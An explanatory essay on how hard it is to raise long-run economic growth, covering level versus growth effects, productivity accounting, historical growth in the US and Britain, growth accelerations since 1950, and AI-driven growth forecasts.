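# How hard it is to raise long-run economic growth, and what doubling it from 2 to 4 percent would mean

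## What is a long-run growth rate, and how does raising it differ from a one-off gain?

Economic growth is the increase over time in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. Its long-run rate is the average pace of that increase over decades, after booms and recessions have cancelled out. In the United States, output per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for about 150 years, and economists disagree about what, if anything, could permanently raise that rate. Much of the argument depends on the difference between raising the level of output and raising its long-run growth rate. People often call both "more growth", but a country can become permanently richer than it would have been without growing faster in the long run.

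### What the figures measure

Economists usually measure growth using gross domestic product, or GDP. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines it as the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Counting only final goods avoids counting the flour in a loaf of bread twice. Economists take out inflation to get "real" GDP, then divide by population. Output that only keeps pace with population leaves the average person no better off, as Macmillan's *Long-Run Economic Growth*, a textbook chapter, explains. The result is also called "income per person", because whatever buyers pay for output becomes somebody's income. The OECD warns that GDP is a limited measure of material living standards and a poor measure of wellbeing.

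GDP per person can rise simply because people work more. There are only so many hours in a week, though, so over many decades what counts is labour productivity, meaning output per hour worked. And output per hour can itself rise for quite different reasons: workers may have more schooling or more machines, or someone may have found a better way of doing the job. Total factor productivity (TFP) is an attempt to isolate that last source. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in the *Office of Productivity and Technology* chapter of its handbook, gets at it by subtraction:

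$$g_{TFP} = g_Q - \omega_K\, g_K - \omega_L\, g_L$$

$g_Q$ is the growth of output, $g_K$ the growth of capital (machines, buildings, software) and $g_L$ the growth of labour. The weights $\omega_K$ and $\omega_L$ are the shares of income that go to capital and labour, and they add up to one. Suppose output and capital both grow by 3 percent a year and labour by 1 percent, with a weight of one third on capital and two thirds on labour. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and labour for about 0.67, which leaves 1.33 for TFP. TFP, which the economist Moses Abramovitz called a "measure of our ignorance", is whatever remains, so it also includes better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources to more productive uses.

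The subtraction arguably gives technology too little credit. In the example, output per hour grows by 2 percent a year, and TFP seems to explain only two thirds of that, with extra capital per worker explaining the rest. But firms could add that capital only because output was rising. Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, therefore credits capital only to the extent that it grows faster than output. In the example it doesn't, so TFP explains the full 2 percent. For American private business between 1948 and 2013, Jones finds that output per hour grew by 2.5 percent a year. TFP contributed 2.0 percentage points of that, changes in the workforce, such as more education, contributed 0.3, and capital contributed 0.1.

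All of these series fluctuate from year to year. A growth rate measured from the bottom of a recession to the top of the next boom overstates long-run growth, which is why Jones measures from one business-cycle peak to another. Lucas (1988), in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, observed that growth rates in advanced countries are very stable over long periods if they are averaged over enough years to remove the cycle. Poorer countries have had sudden, large changes in growth in both directions.

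That contrast largely reflects where new technology comes from. Jones uses "frontier" to mean the richest group of countries at a given time, usually represented by the United States. A frontier economy already uses the best technology available, so in the long run it can grow only as new ideas appear. A poorer country can adopt what already works elsewhere, and this catch-up growth can be far faster. But it tends to slow as the gap closes, so a period of rapid catch-up is weak evidence of how fast frontier economies can grow.

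Percentage points are easily confused with percent changes. Statistics Finland's *Per cent vs percentage point* gives the example of inflation dropping from 3 to 2 percent, a fall of one percentage point but of 33.3 percent. Raising growth from 2 to 4 percent a year adds two percentage points and doubles the rate. If growth starts at 2 percent, "1 percent more growth" could mean 3 percent a year or 2.02 percent.

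### Four kinds of change

Economists usually plot income on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal percentage changes. On Jones's chart of American income, each gridline marks twice the income of the one below it. Steady growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate.

If a country scraps a wasteful regulation and output jumps by 10 percent, with nothing else changing, the country will be 10 percent richer in every later year than it would have been. After the jump, its growth rate will return to what it was before. Lucas calls this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect, which changes the growth rate itself.

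Most gains arrive gradually. Suppose a country raises investment from 20 to 30 percent of its GDP and keeps it there. In the standard growth model, which goes back to Robert Solow, the ratio of capital to output eventually rises by half as well. If capital earns a third of income, output per hour rises with the square root of that ratio, so it ends up about 22 percent higher. Spread over forty years, that is an extra half a percentage point of growth a year. The extra growth ends after this period of adjustment, which economists call a transition, because each added machine contributes less than the last and the larger stock needs more investment just to replace what wears out. According to a Macmillan textbook chapter, higher saving brings a period of rapid growth and, in the end, only a level effect. On the chart, the line steepens for a while, then returns to its old slope at a higher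 level.

Recovery from a war works similarly. West Germany grew very fast after 1945 as it rebuilt its capital. By 1980, according to DeLong's *Using the Solow Growth Model*, growth in German income per person had slowed to the American rate.

Raising the growth rate permanently is much harder than achieving a one-off gain. The steady-state growth rate is the constant rate at which a model economy grows once all adjustment is over, and raising it requires technology to keep improving at a faster rate. The line on the chart becomes permanently steeper, so the gap between the new path and the old one keeps widening.

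Finally, the growth rate might itself keep rising, in which case the line curves upward and never straightens. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, separate two versions of this. In a "Type I" explosion the growth rate climbs without bound but is finite at every date, as it would be if growth went from 2 to 4 to 8 percent at intervals of 25 years. In a "Type II" explosion output becomes infinite by a definite date. The second sounds absurd, but a simple equation produces it. Let technology $A$ improve according to

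$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{1+\phi}, \qquad \phi > 0,$$

so that the growth rate, $cA^{\phi}$, is higher the more technology there already is. The solution reaches infinity at $t^* = 1/(\phi\, c\, A_0^{\phi})$, where $A_0$ is the starting level. Take $\phi = 1$, a starting level of 1 and initial growth of 2 percent a year. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5, the third 6.25, and the whole infinite series of doublings fits into 50 years. Nobody expects an actual economy to produce infinite output. The sensible reading is that growth would get very fast until something outside the equation stopped it.

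The table shows each of these paths for an economy that starts with an income of 100. The last row uses the equation just given.

| Path | Start | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent throughout | 100 | 122 | 149 | 181 | 221 |
| One-off gain of 10 percent, then 2 percent | 110 | 134 | 163 | 199 | 243 |
| 3 percent for ten years, then 2 percent | 100 | 134 | 164 | 200 | 243 |
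| 3 percent throughout | 100 | 134 | 181 | 243 | 326 |
| Rate that keeps rising from 2 percent | 100 | 125 | 167 | 250 | 500 |

At year 10 the temporary boost and the permanent one are identical, and the path that will eventually far exceed both is still behind them. A decade of data is not enough to distinguish these cases without knowing why growth rose.

### Why a good decade can be a level effect

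The third row shows the case that people most often mistake for a change in long-run growth. Ten years at 3 percent multiply income by 1.344, while ten years at 2 percent multiply it by 1.219, so the faster decade leaves income about 10 percent higher. Growth then goes back to 2 percent, and the gap stays at about 10 percent. The gap in dollars keeps widening only because both incomes are growing, though this can give the impression that the boost is still at work. The economy reaches every later level of income about five years earlier than it would have without the faster decade.

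Permanently raising national income by ten percent would still be a very large gain, even though it wouldn't raise the long-run growth rate. Most economic policies are unlikely to deliver even a fraction of that.

The difference between a one-off gain and a higher long-run growth rate often appears in forecasts about AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) turns several published predictions into year-by-year paths for world output. In one, a predicted AI gain of 7 percent over ten years becomes 0.68 percent a year. This is a level effect, because growth returns to its historical rate of 2.07 percent from 2036. In a much more dramatic scenario, growth rises linearly over twenty years to 18 percent a year and stays there, which is a long transition to a new steady rate.

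The source of a boom gives some clue to whether it is a one-off gain or a rise in the long-run growth rate. In the RAND primer *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, Sytsma (2025) warns that a temporary surge in investment can raise output per hour and mislead people about the economy's long-term course if innovation hasn't improved. Total factor productivity (TFP) is a better guide than output per hour, though a rise in TFP can be temporary too.

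### Two meanings of "explosive growth"

Writers on AI and growth use the word "explosive" in two senses, and sometimes the same writer uses both. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses it for growth of gross world product, the GDP of the whole world, above 30 percent a year. That is about ten times the average since 1900 and would double the world economy every two or three years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, set a similar threshold of ten times the growth rate typical of today's frontier economies. But in Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, "explosive" means superexponential, so that the growth rate keeps rising. This is the fourth kind of change above, and it involves no threshold.

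Growth can be explosive in the sense of being very fast without accelerating. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, model an economy in which machines can do all the work but still need land and other natural resources, which earn 5 percent of income. Long-run output growth equals TFP growth divided by the share of income going to inputs that cannot be accumulated. Today those inputs are mostly labour, and their share is about two thirds, so with a constant population, TFP growth of 1.33 percent gives output growth of 2 percent. If the share fell to 5 percent, the same TFP growth would give output growth of about 27 percent a year. That is explosive by Erdil and Besiroglu's standard and just short of Davidson's threshold, but the rate is constant, so the line on the chart is extremely steep but straight.

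In the reverse case, the growth rate rises forever, but slowly. Jones (2026), in slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, simulates an economy in which automation speeds up the discovery of ideas and new ideas speed up automation. "Weak links", essential tasks that machines can't yet do, hold back total output. Jones concludes that growth could explode, "but slowly!"

### Why AI has revived the question

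If frontier growth comes from new ideas, a technology that only makes existing work cheaper should mostly produce one-off gains, while one that changes how people find ideas might raise the long-run growth rate. Aghion and colleagues list research tasks that machines have already taken over or sped up, such as analysing data, solving mathematical problems and sequencing genomes. Jones wrote in a 2026 essay that computers invert matrices very quickly, but humans must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Trammell and Korinek argue that sufficiently advanced AI could differ from every earlier technology by automating research and development completely, including the work of building better AI.

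Jones also takes seriously the possibility of "business as usual". Electricity, semiconductors and the internet did not push American growth above its old trend, and perhaps growth would have slowed without a steady supply of inventions that large. AI might be the next such invention, keeping growth at 2 percent for a few more decades. Even if AI eventually raises the growth rate, Jones expects weak links to delay the large gains. He compares AI with electricity and computers, which took about 50 years to change the economy. The Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post on the essay, stresses this delay.

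## How steady has growth been in the richest economies?

Jones reports that American income per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, an almost twentyfold increase. On a logarithmic chart, it has stayed close to a straight line. The largest departures are the fall during the Great Depression of the 1930s and the rebound during and after the Second World War, both of which the Conversable Economist points out. After both, income returned to roughly the same line.

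Growth has varied somewhat around 2 percent a year. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) puts it at 1.75 percent from 1870 to 1929 and 1.95 percent from 1950 to 1994. Within the later period, it was 2.20 percent in the 1950s and 1960s and 1.74 percent after 1970. The choice of years also affects the average. *Effects of Income Tax Changes on Economic Growth* (Gale and Samwick 2014) reports 2.2 percent for both 1870–1912 and 1947–1999, but the second period ends in a boom. Still, the highest and lowest of these figures differ by only about half a percentage point, a quarter of the increase needed to go from 2 to 4 percent.

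### Steady income, uneven productivity

Productivity has been much less regular. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University and author of the history *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), estimates that total factor productivity (TFP) grew as follows:

| Period | TFP growth, percent a year |
|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.89 |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57 |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03 |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40 |

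So TFP grew more than three times as fast in the half-century after 1920 as in the quarter-century after 1970, and the revival of the late 1990s brought back only a little over half of the old rate. Output per hour has slowed as well. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from a technology-policy think tank, puts its growth at 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 and 1.6 percent since. (Such figures vary with what they cover. Gordon (2018) measures output per hour for the whole economy, while the more familiar series covers only the business sector.)

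How can income have been so steady if productivity wasn't? Part of the answer is an identity that Merchants and Mechanics' *One Hundred and Fifty Years of American Growth* (2017), an article on Gordon's book, sets out:

$$\text{output per person} = \text{output per hour} \times \text{hours of work per person}$$

The growth rate of income per person is approximately the sum of the growth rates of the two terms on the right. If output per hour grows by 2.5 percent a year while hours per person shrink by 0.5 percent, income per person grows by 2 percent. It also grows by 2 percent if output per hour grows by 1.6 percent and hours per person grow by 0.4 percent. Hours per person depend on how long people work and how many of them have jobs. In the United States, hours per person grew in the 1960s and 1970s, which partly offset the effect of slowing productivity growth on income.

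Extra machines and schooling can also make output per hour grow faster than TFP for a while. Gordon's TFP figures also come from the ordinary subtraction method. Jones prefers to count capital's contribution only when capital grows faster than output. With a capital weight of one third, his method raises each of Gordon's numbers by half. The first becomes about 2.8 percent and the last 0.6 percent, so growth is just as uneven.

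Income growth slowed after 1970, but a logarithmic chart makes this hard to see. Growing at 1.5 percent instead of 2 percent for 25 years leaves a country almost 12 percent poorer than it would have been. The income scale on Jones's chart runs from 4,000 to 64,000 dollars, so this gap takes up less than a twentieth of the chart's height. The 2 percent record therefore describes income over many decades and doesn't show that technology has advanced at a constant pace.

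### Jones's test

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, economists developed "endogenous growth" models, in which the long-run growth rate depends on choices made inside the economy rather than on technology that arrives from outside, as in Solow's older model. The new models were exciting partly because they implied that governments could raise growth permanently in many ways. A literature review of the time listed at least ten possible determinants of long-run growth, including investment, schooling, exports, property rights and regulation.

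Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, pointed out that endogenous growth models are easy to check. If a model makes the growth rate depend on some variable, and that variable rises permanently, growth should rise permanently too. If it doesn't, either the variable has no permanent effect on growth or something else has offset that effect.

Many of the proposed determinants of growth had risen. Americans aged 25 and over averaged 9.3 years of education in 1950 and 12.6 in 1986. Many rich countries became more open to trade after the Second World War and invested a larger share of their output in equipment.

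To see whether growth had risen, Jones imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of American GDP per person since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The forecast would have been only about 5 percent too high. Growth averaged 1.81 percent a year before 1929 and 1.75 percent afterwards. Jones also formally tested the growth rates for an upward trend, persistent shocks, and a jump in the average at some unknown date, and found no lasting change.

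These formal tests can miss large changes in growth. Jones compared 1880–1929 with 1950–1987 and found a difference in average growth of 0.1 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.69 to +1.88. The test therefore could not rule out a near doubling of the underlying growth rate. The interval is so wide because yearly growth varies a lot and the test treats each year as a separate noisy reading of the average.

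The 1929 forecast is better evidence if the effects of booms and slumps fade and income returns to its trend. An extra 1.88 points of growth a year from 1950 to 1987 would have doubled income relative to the old trend, but actual income ended up slightly below that trend. Economists still disagree about whether the effects of shocks to income fade in this way. If the effects last, a long run of bad luck could have hidden a higher underlying growth rate, though it would have taken a great deal of bad luck.

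Jones then tested investment directly. In the simplest endogenous growth models, known as "AK" models, output is proportional to capital and the growth rate is

$$g = A\,i - \delta,$$

where $i$ is the share of output that the economy invests, $A$ is output per unit of capital and $\delta$ is the rate at which capital wears out. If $A$ is one third, every extra percentage point of investment adds a third of a point to growth for ever. Between the early 1950s and the late 1980s, investment in equipment went from 4.4 to 7.2 percent of GDP in the United States, from 4.3 to 8.0 percent in France and from 3.4 to 9.8 percent in Japan. Growth in rich countries stayed flat or fell.

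The American evidence is the weakest, because total investment rose by less than two points and much of the rise went to replacing equipment that wears out quickly. But Jones also estimated, using data from 15 rich countries, that a permanent increase of one percentage point in the share of output invested typically raised growth for less than eight years and left income about 1 percent higher. This is a level effect, and it is slightly smaller than the Solow model would predict.

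Models in which growth depends on the amount of research did even worse, because the number of American scientists and engineers doing research had grown more than fivefold since 1950.

### Is the steady line only American?

Jones ran the same tests on 14 other rich countries, and the results were more mixed. Several grew faster after the Second World War than before it and then slowed down. Jones attributes this to the rebuilding of lost capital, as in West Germany. Japan's growth rate jumped after the war and then declined for decades, while the American rate fluctuated around the same average throughout.

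Ben-David, Lumsdaine and Papell (2001), in *Unit Roots, Postwar Slowdowns and Long-Run Growth*, studied such changes more systematically. They took GDP per person in 16 countries, in most cases from 1870 to 1989, and allowed each country's trend line to break twice. At each break, the line could jump up or down and change slope. They tried every possible pair of break years and kept the pair that gave the strongest evidence that GDP per person returns to its trend after a shock. For 12 of the 16 countries, that evidence was strong enough to reject the hypothesis that shocks never wear off.

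The table gives their growth rates for seven of those 12 countries, in percent a year.

| Country | Breaks | Before the first | Between the two | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1929, 1955 | 1.77 | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| Canada | 1908, 1928 | 1.98 | 1.76 | 2.35 |
| United Kingdom | 1918, 1945 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 2.13 |
| France | 1939, 1974 | 1.29 | 3.49 | 1.86 |
| Denmark | 1939, 1975 | 1.53 | 2.70 | 1.53 |
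| Norway | 1917, 1939 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 3.21 |
| Japan | 1944, 1973 | 1.69 | 7.68 | 3.29 |

The United States is unusual because its growth after 1955 was only 5 percent faster than before 1929, while the average country in the sample roughly doubled its rate between the first period and the last. Even after slowing sharply in the 1970s, France grew 45 percent faster than it had before 1939. Ben-David and colleagues seem right to warn against judging theories of growth on the American record alone.

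Later studies mostly found the same. Chen and Zivot used Bayesian methods and also found that most of the countries grew faster after the war than before their first break. Papell and Prodan (2014), in *Long run time series tests of constant steady-state growth*, used more than 139 years of data and found that a single unbroken trend was enough to describe income in the United States and Canada. Three other OECD countries had shifts in the level of income but not in its growth rate, and seven more and four Asian economies had shifts in both.

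These shifts might show that the long-run growth rate can be raised, but most of these countries were poorer than the United States for much of the period and had room for catch-up growth. Rebuilding also mattered, since countries whose incomes had fallen further at their first break tended to grow faster afterwards. Ben-David and colleagues concede that, with a limited span of data, GDP figures alone cannot distinguish a new steady-state rate from a very long transition. Papell and Prodan disagree and conclude that transitions do not drive their results. A higher steady-state rate would be more plausible if the United States, which had the least to copy from other countries, had shared in the increase.

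### Taxes and growth pledges

Schooling and investment rose gradually, so it is hard to say when their effects should have appeared, but American income taxes rose suddenly. *Non-linear Effects of Taxation on Growth* (Jaimovich and Rebelo, 2012) reports that federal income tax revenue was less than 2 percent of GDP between 1913 and 1940 and about 15 percent by the early 1940s. Taxes never returned to their pre-war level. If taxing income lowers the long-run growth rate by much, American growth should have dropped in the 1940s and stayed down.

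Stokey and Rebelo (1995), in *Growth Effects of Flat-Rate Taxes*, used this episode to judge models whose estimates of what tax reform could add to American growth ranged from zero to eight percentage points a year. Average growth before and after the war did not differ by a statistically significant amount, so they concluded that tax reform would have little or no effect on the growth rate.

Gale and Samwick compare growth in the United States over a longer period. From 1870 to 1912 the country had no income tax, and tax revenue was about 3 percent of GDP. From 1947 to 2000 the top income tax rate averaged 66 percent, and federal revenue was about 18 percent of GDP. Growth per person was about the same in both periods.

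Taxes could still have a large effect on the level of output, for example by discouraging work. Jaimovich and Rebelo also argue that their effect on growth may be small at ordinary rates and very large at extreme ones. In their model, a small number of exceptionally able people produce most of the innovation. A moderate tax drives out only marginal innovators, who contribute little, while a punitive one drives out the best. Voters who benefit from growth avoid punitive rates, so the historical record contains few examples of them. China before its reforms and India under its old licensing system both severely weakened incentives to invest, and both grew slowly. The American evidence covers only policies that a rich democracy has been willing to try, and it would be a mistake to extend it to far more extreme ones.

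Politicians have been more optimistic than the record warrants. In January 2017 the new Trump administration promised on the White House website to return the United States to 4 percent annual growth. Its first budget, a few months later, assumed a sustained 3 percent. These targets were for total GDP, so they were less ambitious than the same rates would be for income per person. With population growth of about half a percent a year, 3 percent GDP growth means about 2.5 percent per person. GDP grew by about 3 percent in 2018 and more slowly in 2019, and then the pandemic brought a recession. Growth stayed below 4 percent in all three years before the pandemic, though three years are too few to measure a long-run rate.

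Earlier tax cuts have had longer to show results. The 1981 act cut personal income tax rates by 23 percent across the board, and a strong recovery followed. Gale and Samwick cite work by Martin Feldstein and Douglas Elmendorf that attributes the recovery to monetary policy and finds that the tax cuts had almost no net effect on growth. After the cuts of 2001 and 2003, income per person grew by 1.5 percent a year until 2007, compared with 2.3 percent from 1950 to 2001. Growth was faster after the tax increases of 1993 than after the cuts of 2001, though the two came at different points in the business cycle. The effect of any one tax law is hard to isolate, and growth might have been lower without the cuts, but the aggregate figures show no sign that they changed the long-run rate.

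### Could offsetting forces have hidden real effects?

A flat growth rate, however, shows only that the forces acting on growth roughly cancelled out. Schooling and investment may each have raised the growth rate while something else lowered it, just as computers may only have kept growth from slowing. Jaimovich and Rebelo admit in a footnote that they cannot rule out such a coincidence for the wartime taxes.

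For another force to have hidden the effect of a sudden change like those taxes, it had to arrive in the same decade, raise growth by about as much as the taxes lowered it, and then persist. This is conceivable, because the war changed much else, including the size of government and its spending on research. But if the taxes had lowered growth by several percentage points a year, the other force would have had to be enormous. The tests are therefore much better at ruling out large effects than small ones. An effect of a quarter of a percentage point a year could easily have gone unnoticed.

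When a supposed cause of growth has risen gradually without raising growth, Jones asks the model's defenders to name the force that offset it. The leading candidates don't explain what offset the rise in investment. Schooling and openness to trade were also rising, which should have added to growth. The oil shocks of the 1970s were one-time events, and energy prices rose less than consumer prices overall from 1950 to 1988. For the research-based models to hold, the drag would have to be even stronger, growing as fast as the number of researchers. Jones called it "intellectually unpleasant" to assume a continual decline in productivity just to rescue a model.

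That complaint is fair if the decline is merely assumed, but much weaker if there is separate evidence for it. Falling research productivity would cause such a decline. If each advance takes more effort than the last, growth slows unless something keeps pushing it up, so a century of great inventions might produce only steady growth. The time-series tests cannot exclude this. They reject models in which more research means faster growth and nothing offsets it, but they cannot show what growth would have been without the research.

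A steady growth rate can also come from a series of one-off gains. Jones points out that if each rise in investment lifts growth for five to eight years, investment that keeps rising for 25 years can lift average growth throughout that period. The same could be true of schooling, which can't keep rising forever. Some of the 2 percent may have come from such gains. If so, the American economy has not been on a balanced growth path, and keeping growth at 2 percent will require new sources as the old ones run out.

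## Has any economy doubled its growth rate, and did it last?

Britain has doubled its growth rate more than once, and the increase lasted. But this took about two centuries, and growth started so low that doubling it made little difference within a lifetime.

| Period | Growth of British income per person, percent a year | Years for income to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1086–1700 | 0.13 | 533 |
| 1700–1870 | 0.48 | 145 |
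| 1870–1980 | 1.24 | 56 |

The first two growth rates come from Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, and the last from Lant Pritchett. The datasets differ, but the gaps between the rates are too large for that to matter. Ben-David and colleagues estimate that British growth rose again after the Second World War, to about 2 percent a year. By then the United States was the frontier economy, so some of this increase was probably Britain catching up.

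### The industrial revolution

Historians usually date the industrial revolution from the 1760s to the 1830s, but growth in those decades was slow. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020) estimates that output per worker was only 16 percent higher in 1820 than in 1770. It grew by 0.43 percent a year from 1770 to 1800, by 0.31 percent from 1800 to 1830 and by 0.92 percent from 1830 to 1860. Total factor productivity grew by 0.32, 0.38 and 0.64 percent a year over the same three periods. Growth in output per worker did more than double, but only after 1830, when the industrial revolution was nearly over.

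Earlier research made the change look much more abrupt. In the 1960s Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that output per worker grew 1.3 percent a year between 1800 and 1830, about four times the current estimate. Economic historians have since revised such figures down, mainly because the famous inventions affected so little of the economy. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4 percent of British workers.

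Slow growth in income per worker also understates how much the economy had changed. Population growth tripled, from about 0.36 percent a year between 1700 and 1770 to 1.13 percent between 1770 and 1820, and in a farming economy more people meant less land per person. Crafts calculates from the experience of earlier centuries that the extra population should have cut real wages by about 25 percent, but they rose by about 12 percent.

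Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, use this pressure on land to work out when English productivity began to grow. The simplest version of their model sets the real wage at

$$W = (1-\alpha)\,A\left(\frac{Z}{L}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $A$ is productivity, $Z$ is the fixed amount of land, $L$ is the number of workers and $\alpha$ measures how strongly crowding lowers wages. If productivity stays constant, wages and population can only move along a single curve. The Black Death of 1348 and later plagues halved the population, and wages rose a great deal, which gives an estimate of $\alpha$. The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630 England was back at almost the same combination of wages and population as in 1300, which could hardly have happened if productivity had grown much in between.

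Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity in England did not grow before 1600, then grew about 2 percent a *decade* from 1600 to 1800 and 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. They attribute much of the faster output growth after 1800 to the declining importance of land, because coal-fired steam engines could produce energy without using much land. The dates are disputed. A rival series by the economic historian Gregory Clark implies that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Apart from Clark's, these estimates all show a slow rise that began well before the steam engine was invented and continued long after.

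### Steam, electricity and computers

Steam, electricity and computers are the standard examples of a "general purpose technology", one that has many uses, improves for decades and makes other inventions possible. Crafts estimated how much steam contributed to the growth of output per worker by adding two things. One is the growth of steam equipment per worker, weighted by the share of national income the equipment earned. The other is the improvement in steam technology itself, weighted by its importance in the economy.

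These weights explain why even a rapidly spreading technology can do little for national growth. Between 1850 and 1870, steam horsepower per worker in stationary engines grew by 5.2 percent a year, according to *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003). But income from the engines was only 1.2 percent of national income, so this added just 0.06 percentage points a year to growth. Improvements in the engines added another 0.06, and railways contributed more than both together.

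The table compares steam with information and communications technology (ICT), meaning computers, software and telecommunications equipment. The steam figures are from Crafts's 2020 paper and include railways. The ICT figures are sums of estimates by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, two economists at the US Federal Reserve, that Crafts reproduced in 2003.

| Technology | Period | Contribution to growth of output per worker or hour, percentage points a year |
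|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| Steam, Britain | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| Steam, Britain | 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| Steam, Britain | 1870–1910 | 0.31 |
| ICT, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| ICT, United States | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| ICT, United States | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Steam's contribution to growth peaked nearly a century after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Early engines burned so much coal that water power remained competitive for decades, and steam only matched water as a source of power in Britain around 1830. Steam power also required moving workers into factories, and electrification later required redesigning production lines (IMF 2025).

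Electricity gave its main boost to American growth about 40 years after the first commercial generating stations, according to Crafts, compared with a lag of about 80 years for Watt's steam engine. This would place the boost around 1920, when the half-century of fast growth in Gordon's TFP figures began, although several other major inventions were also spreading then.

Computers contributed to growth faster still. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, concluded that information and communications technology (ICT) was already contributing a relatively large amount before 1995. Even before 1990, ICT added more to annual growth than steam did at its peak, although Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

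These figures don't measure how much slower growth would have been without the technology. Firms that couldn't buy computers would have bought something else, so the true effect could be smaller than the estimated contribution. It could also be larger, because the estimates leave out benefits that spread to the rest of the economy without anyone paying for them. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which makes ICT look somewhat better than steam, but Crafts thinks this accounts for only about 0.2 percentage points of the difference.

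British growth kept rising even though steam contributed so little before 1830. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the essential change was the "invention of a new method of invention", which sped up technological progress in the long run. The patent record fits this account, with the great inventions coming early and a much larger number of small improvements following. Half of the most important patents granted in England between 1702 and 1841 had appeared by 1794, while half of all patents came after 1823.

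### Growth accelerations since 1950

Since the Second World War, many countries have sped up far more quickly than Britain did. Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2004), in *Growth Accelerations*, searched for such episodes in 110 countries between 1957 and 1992. An episode beginning in year $t$ had to meet three conditions:

$$g_{t,\,t+7} \ge 3.5, \qquad g_{t,\,t+7} - g_{t-7,\,t} \ge 2, \qquad y_{t+7} \ge \max_{i \le t}\, y_i.$$

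Here $g$ is the growth of income per person in percent a year and $y$ is its level. In words, growth had to average at least 3.5 percent a year over eight years and be at least two percentage points faster than before. Income also had to end above its earlier peak, which rules out simple recoveries from a slump.

Hausmann and colleagues found 83 growth accelerations, and 60 of the 110 countries had at least one. The average acceleration was 4.7 percentage points, more than double the two points needed to go from 2 to 4 percent. A typical country had about a 25 percent chance of an acceleration in a given decade. They conclude that rapid growth over the medium term is not tremendously difficult and is within most countries' reach.

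Making the growth last is much harder. Requiring ten years of fast growth instead of eight cuts the number of episodes from 83 to 37. Of the original episodes, 69 could be followed for roughly ten years after the first eight. Growth in that later period was at least 2 percent a year in 37 episodes, between zero and 2 percent in 16, and negative in 16. These countries had just been growing at 3.5 percent or more, so even many of those that still grew by at least 2 percent will have slowed down a lot.

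Some episodes may not have happened. In the main dataset, Haiti's growth accelerated to 12.7 percent a year starting in 1990, but in the World Bank's figures its income per person fell by 5 percent a year over the same period. The two datasets at least roughly agree on most of the episodes that appear in both.

Economic reform was a poor predictor of growth accelerations. Only 14.5 percent of accelerations came with or soon after a major economic liberalisation. Only 18.2 percent of liberalisations led to an acceleration, a weak result given that the average country had a 25 percent chance of one per decade anyway. The full statistical model, which also included political upheavals and export prices, did little better. It gave the accelerations that happened an average probability of only about 10 percent.

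The evidence for reform is somewhat stronger for lasting growth. Liberalisation significantly raised the chance of an acceleration that continued beyond eight years, whereas favourable export prices and financial deregulation mostly predicted booms that did not last. Even so, only 9.1 percent of liberalisations led to a lasting acceleration. In later work on more recent decades, William Easterly finds that growth after reform has been good in Africa and Latin America, though he does not claim that the reforms caused it. Reform may well help, but it is far from a dependable way to speed up growth.

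### Regression to the mean

Mostly, the same countries don't grow quickly decade after decade, although they should if good policies and institutions produced permanently faster growth. *Good Policy or Good Luck?* (Easterly, Kremer and colleagues, 1993) found that a country's growth in one decade had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3 with its growth in the next. (A correlation of 1 would mean that one decade's growth predicted the next perfectly, and zero that it was no help.) Country characteristics such as education and political stability were much more stable, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 over the same intervals, so they can't explain much of the change in growth rates. Growth was no more persistent over longer periods. For 23 countries with data back to 1870, the correlation between one 30-year period and the next was 0.12.

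Luck is one explanation, since a country whose export prices rise for ten years will grow faster during that time whatever its government does. Easterly and colleagues suggest another possibility, that worldwide technology sets every country's long-run growth rate while national characteristics determine how rich each country is relative to the others. On this view, better institutions raise a country's level of income but not its long-run growth rate. Relative incomes are in fact very stable, with a correlation of 0.92 between 1960 and 1988.

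*Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) repeated the exercise with two more decades of data and up to 142 countries. The correlation between a country's growth in one decade and the next was again low, between 0.24 and 0.36. As a rule of thumb, about 30 percent of a country's lead over the world average carries over to the next decade. If average growth is 2 percent, a country growing at 8 percent should expect about 3.8 percent in the next decade. Booms may last somewhat longer than slumps. For countries with above-average growth, about 44 percent of the lead carried over in a typical year, which still implies a fall from 8 percent to about 4.6 percent.

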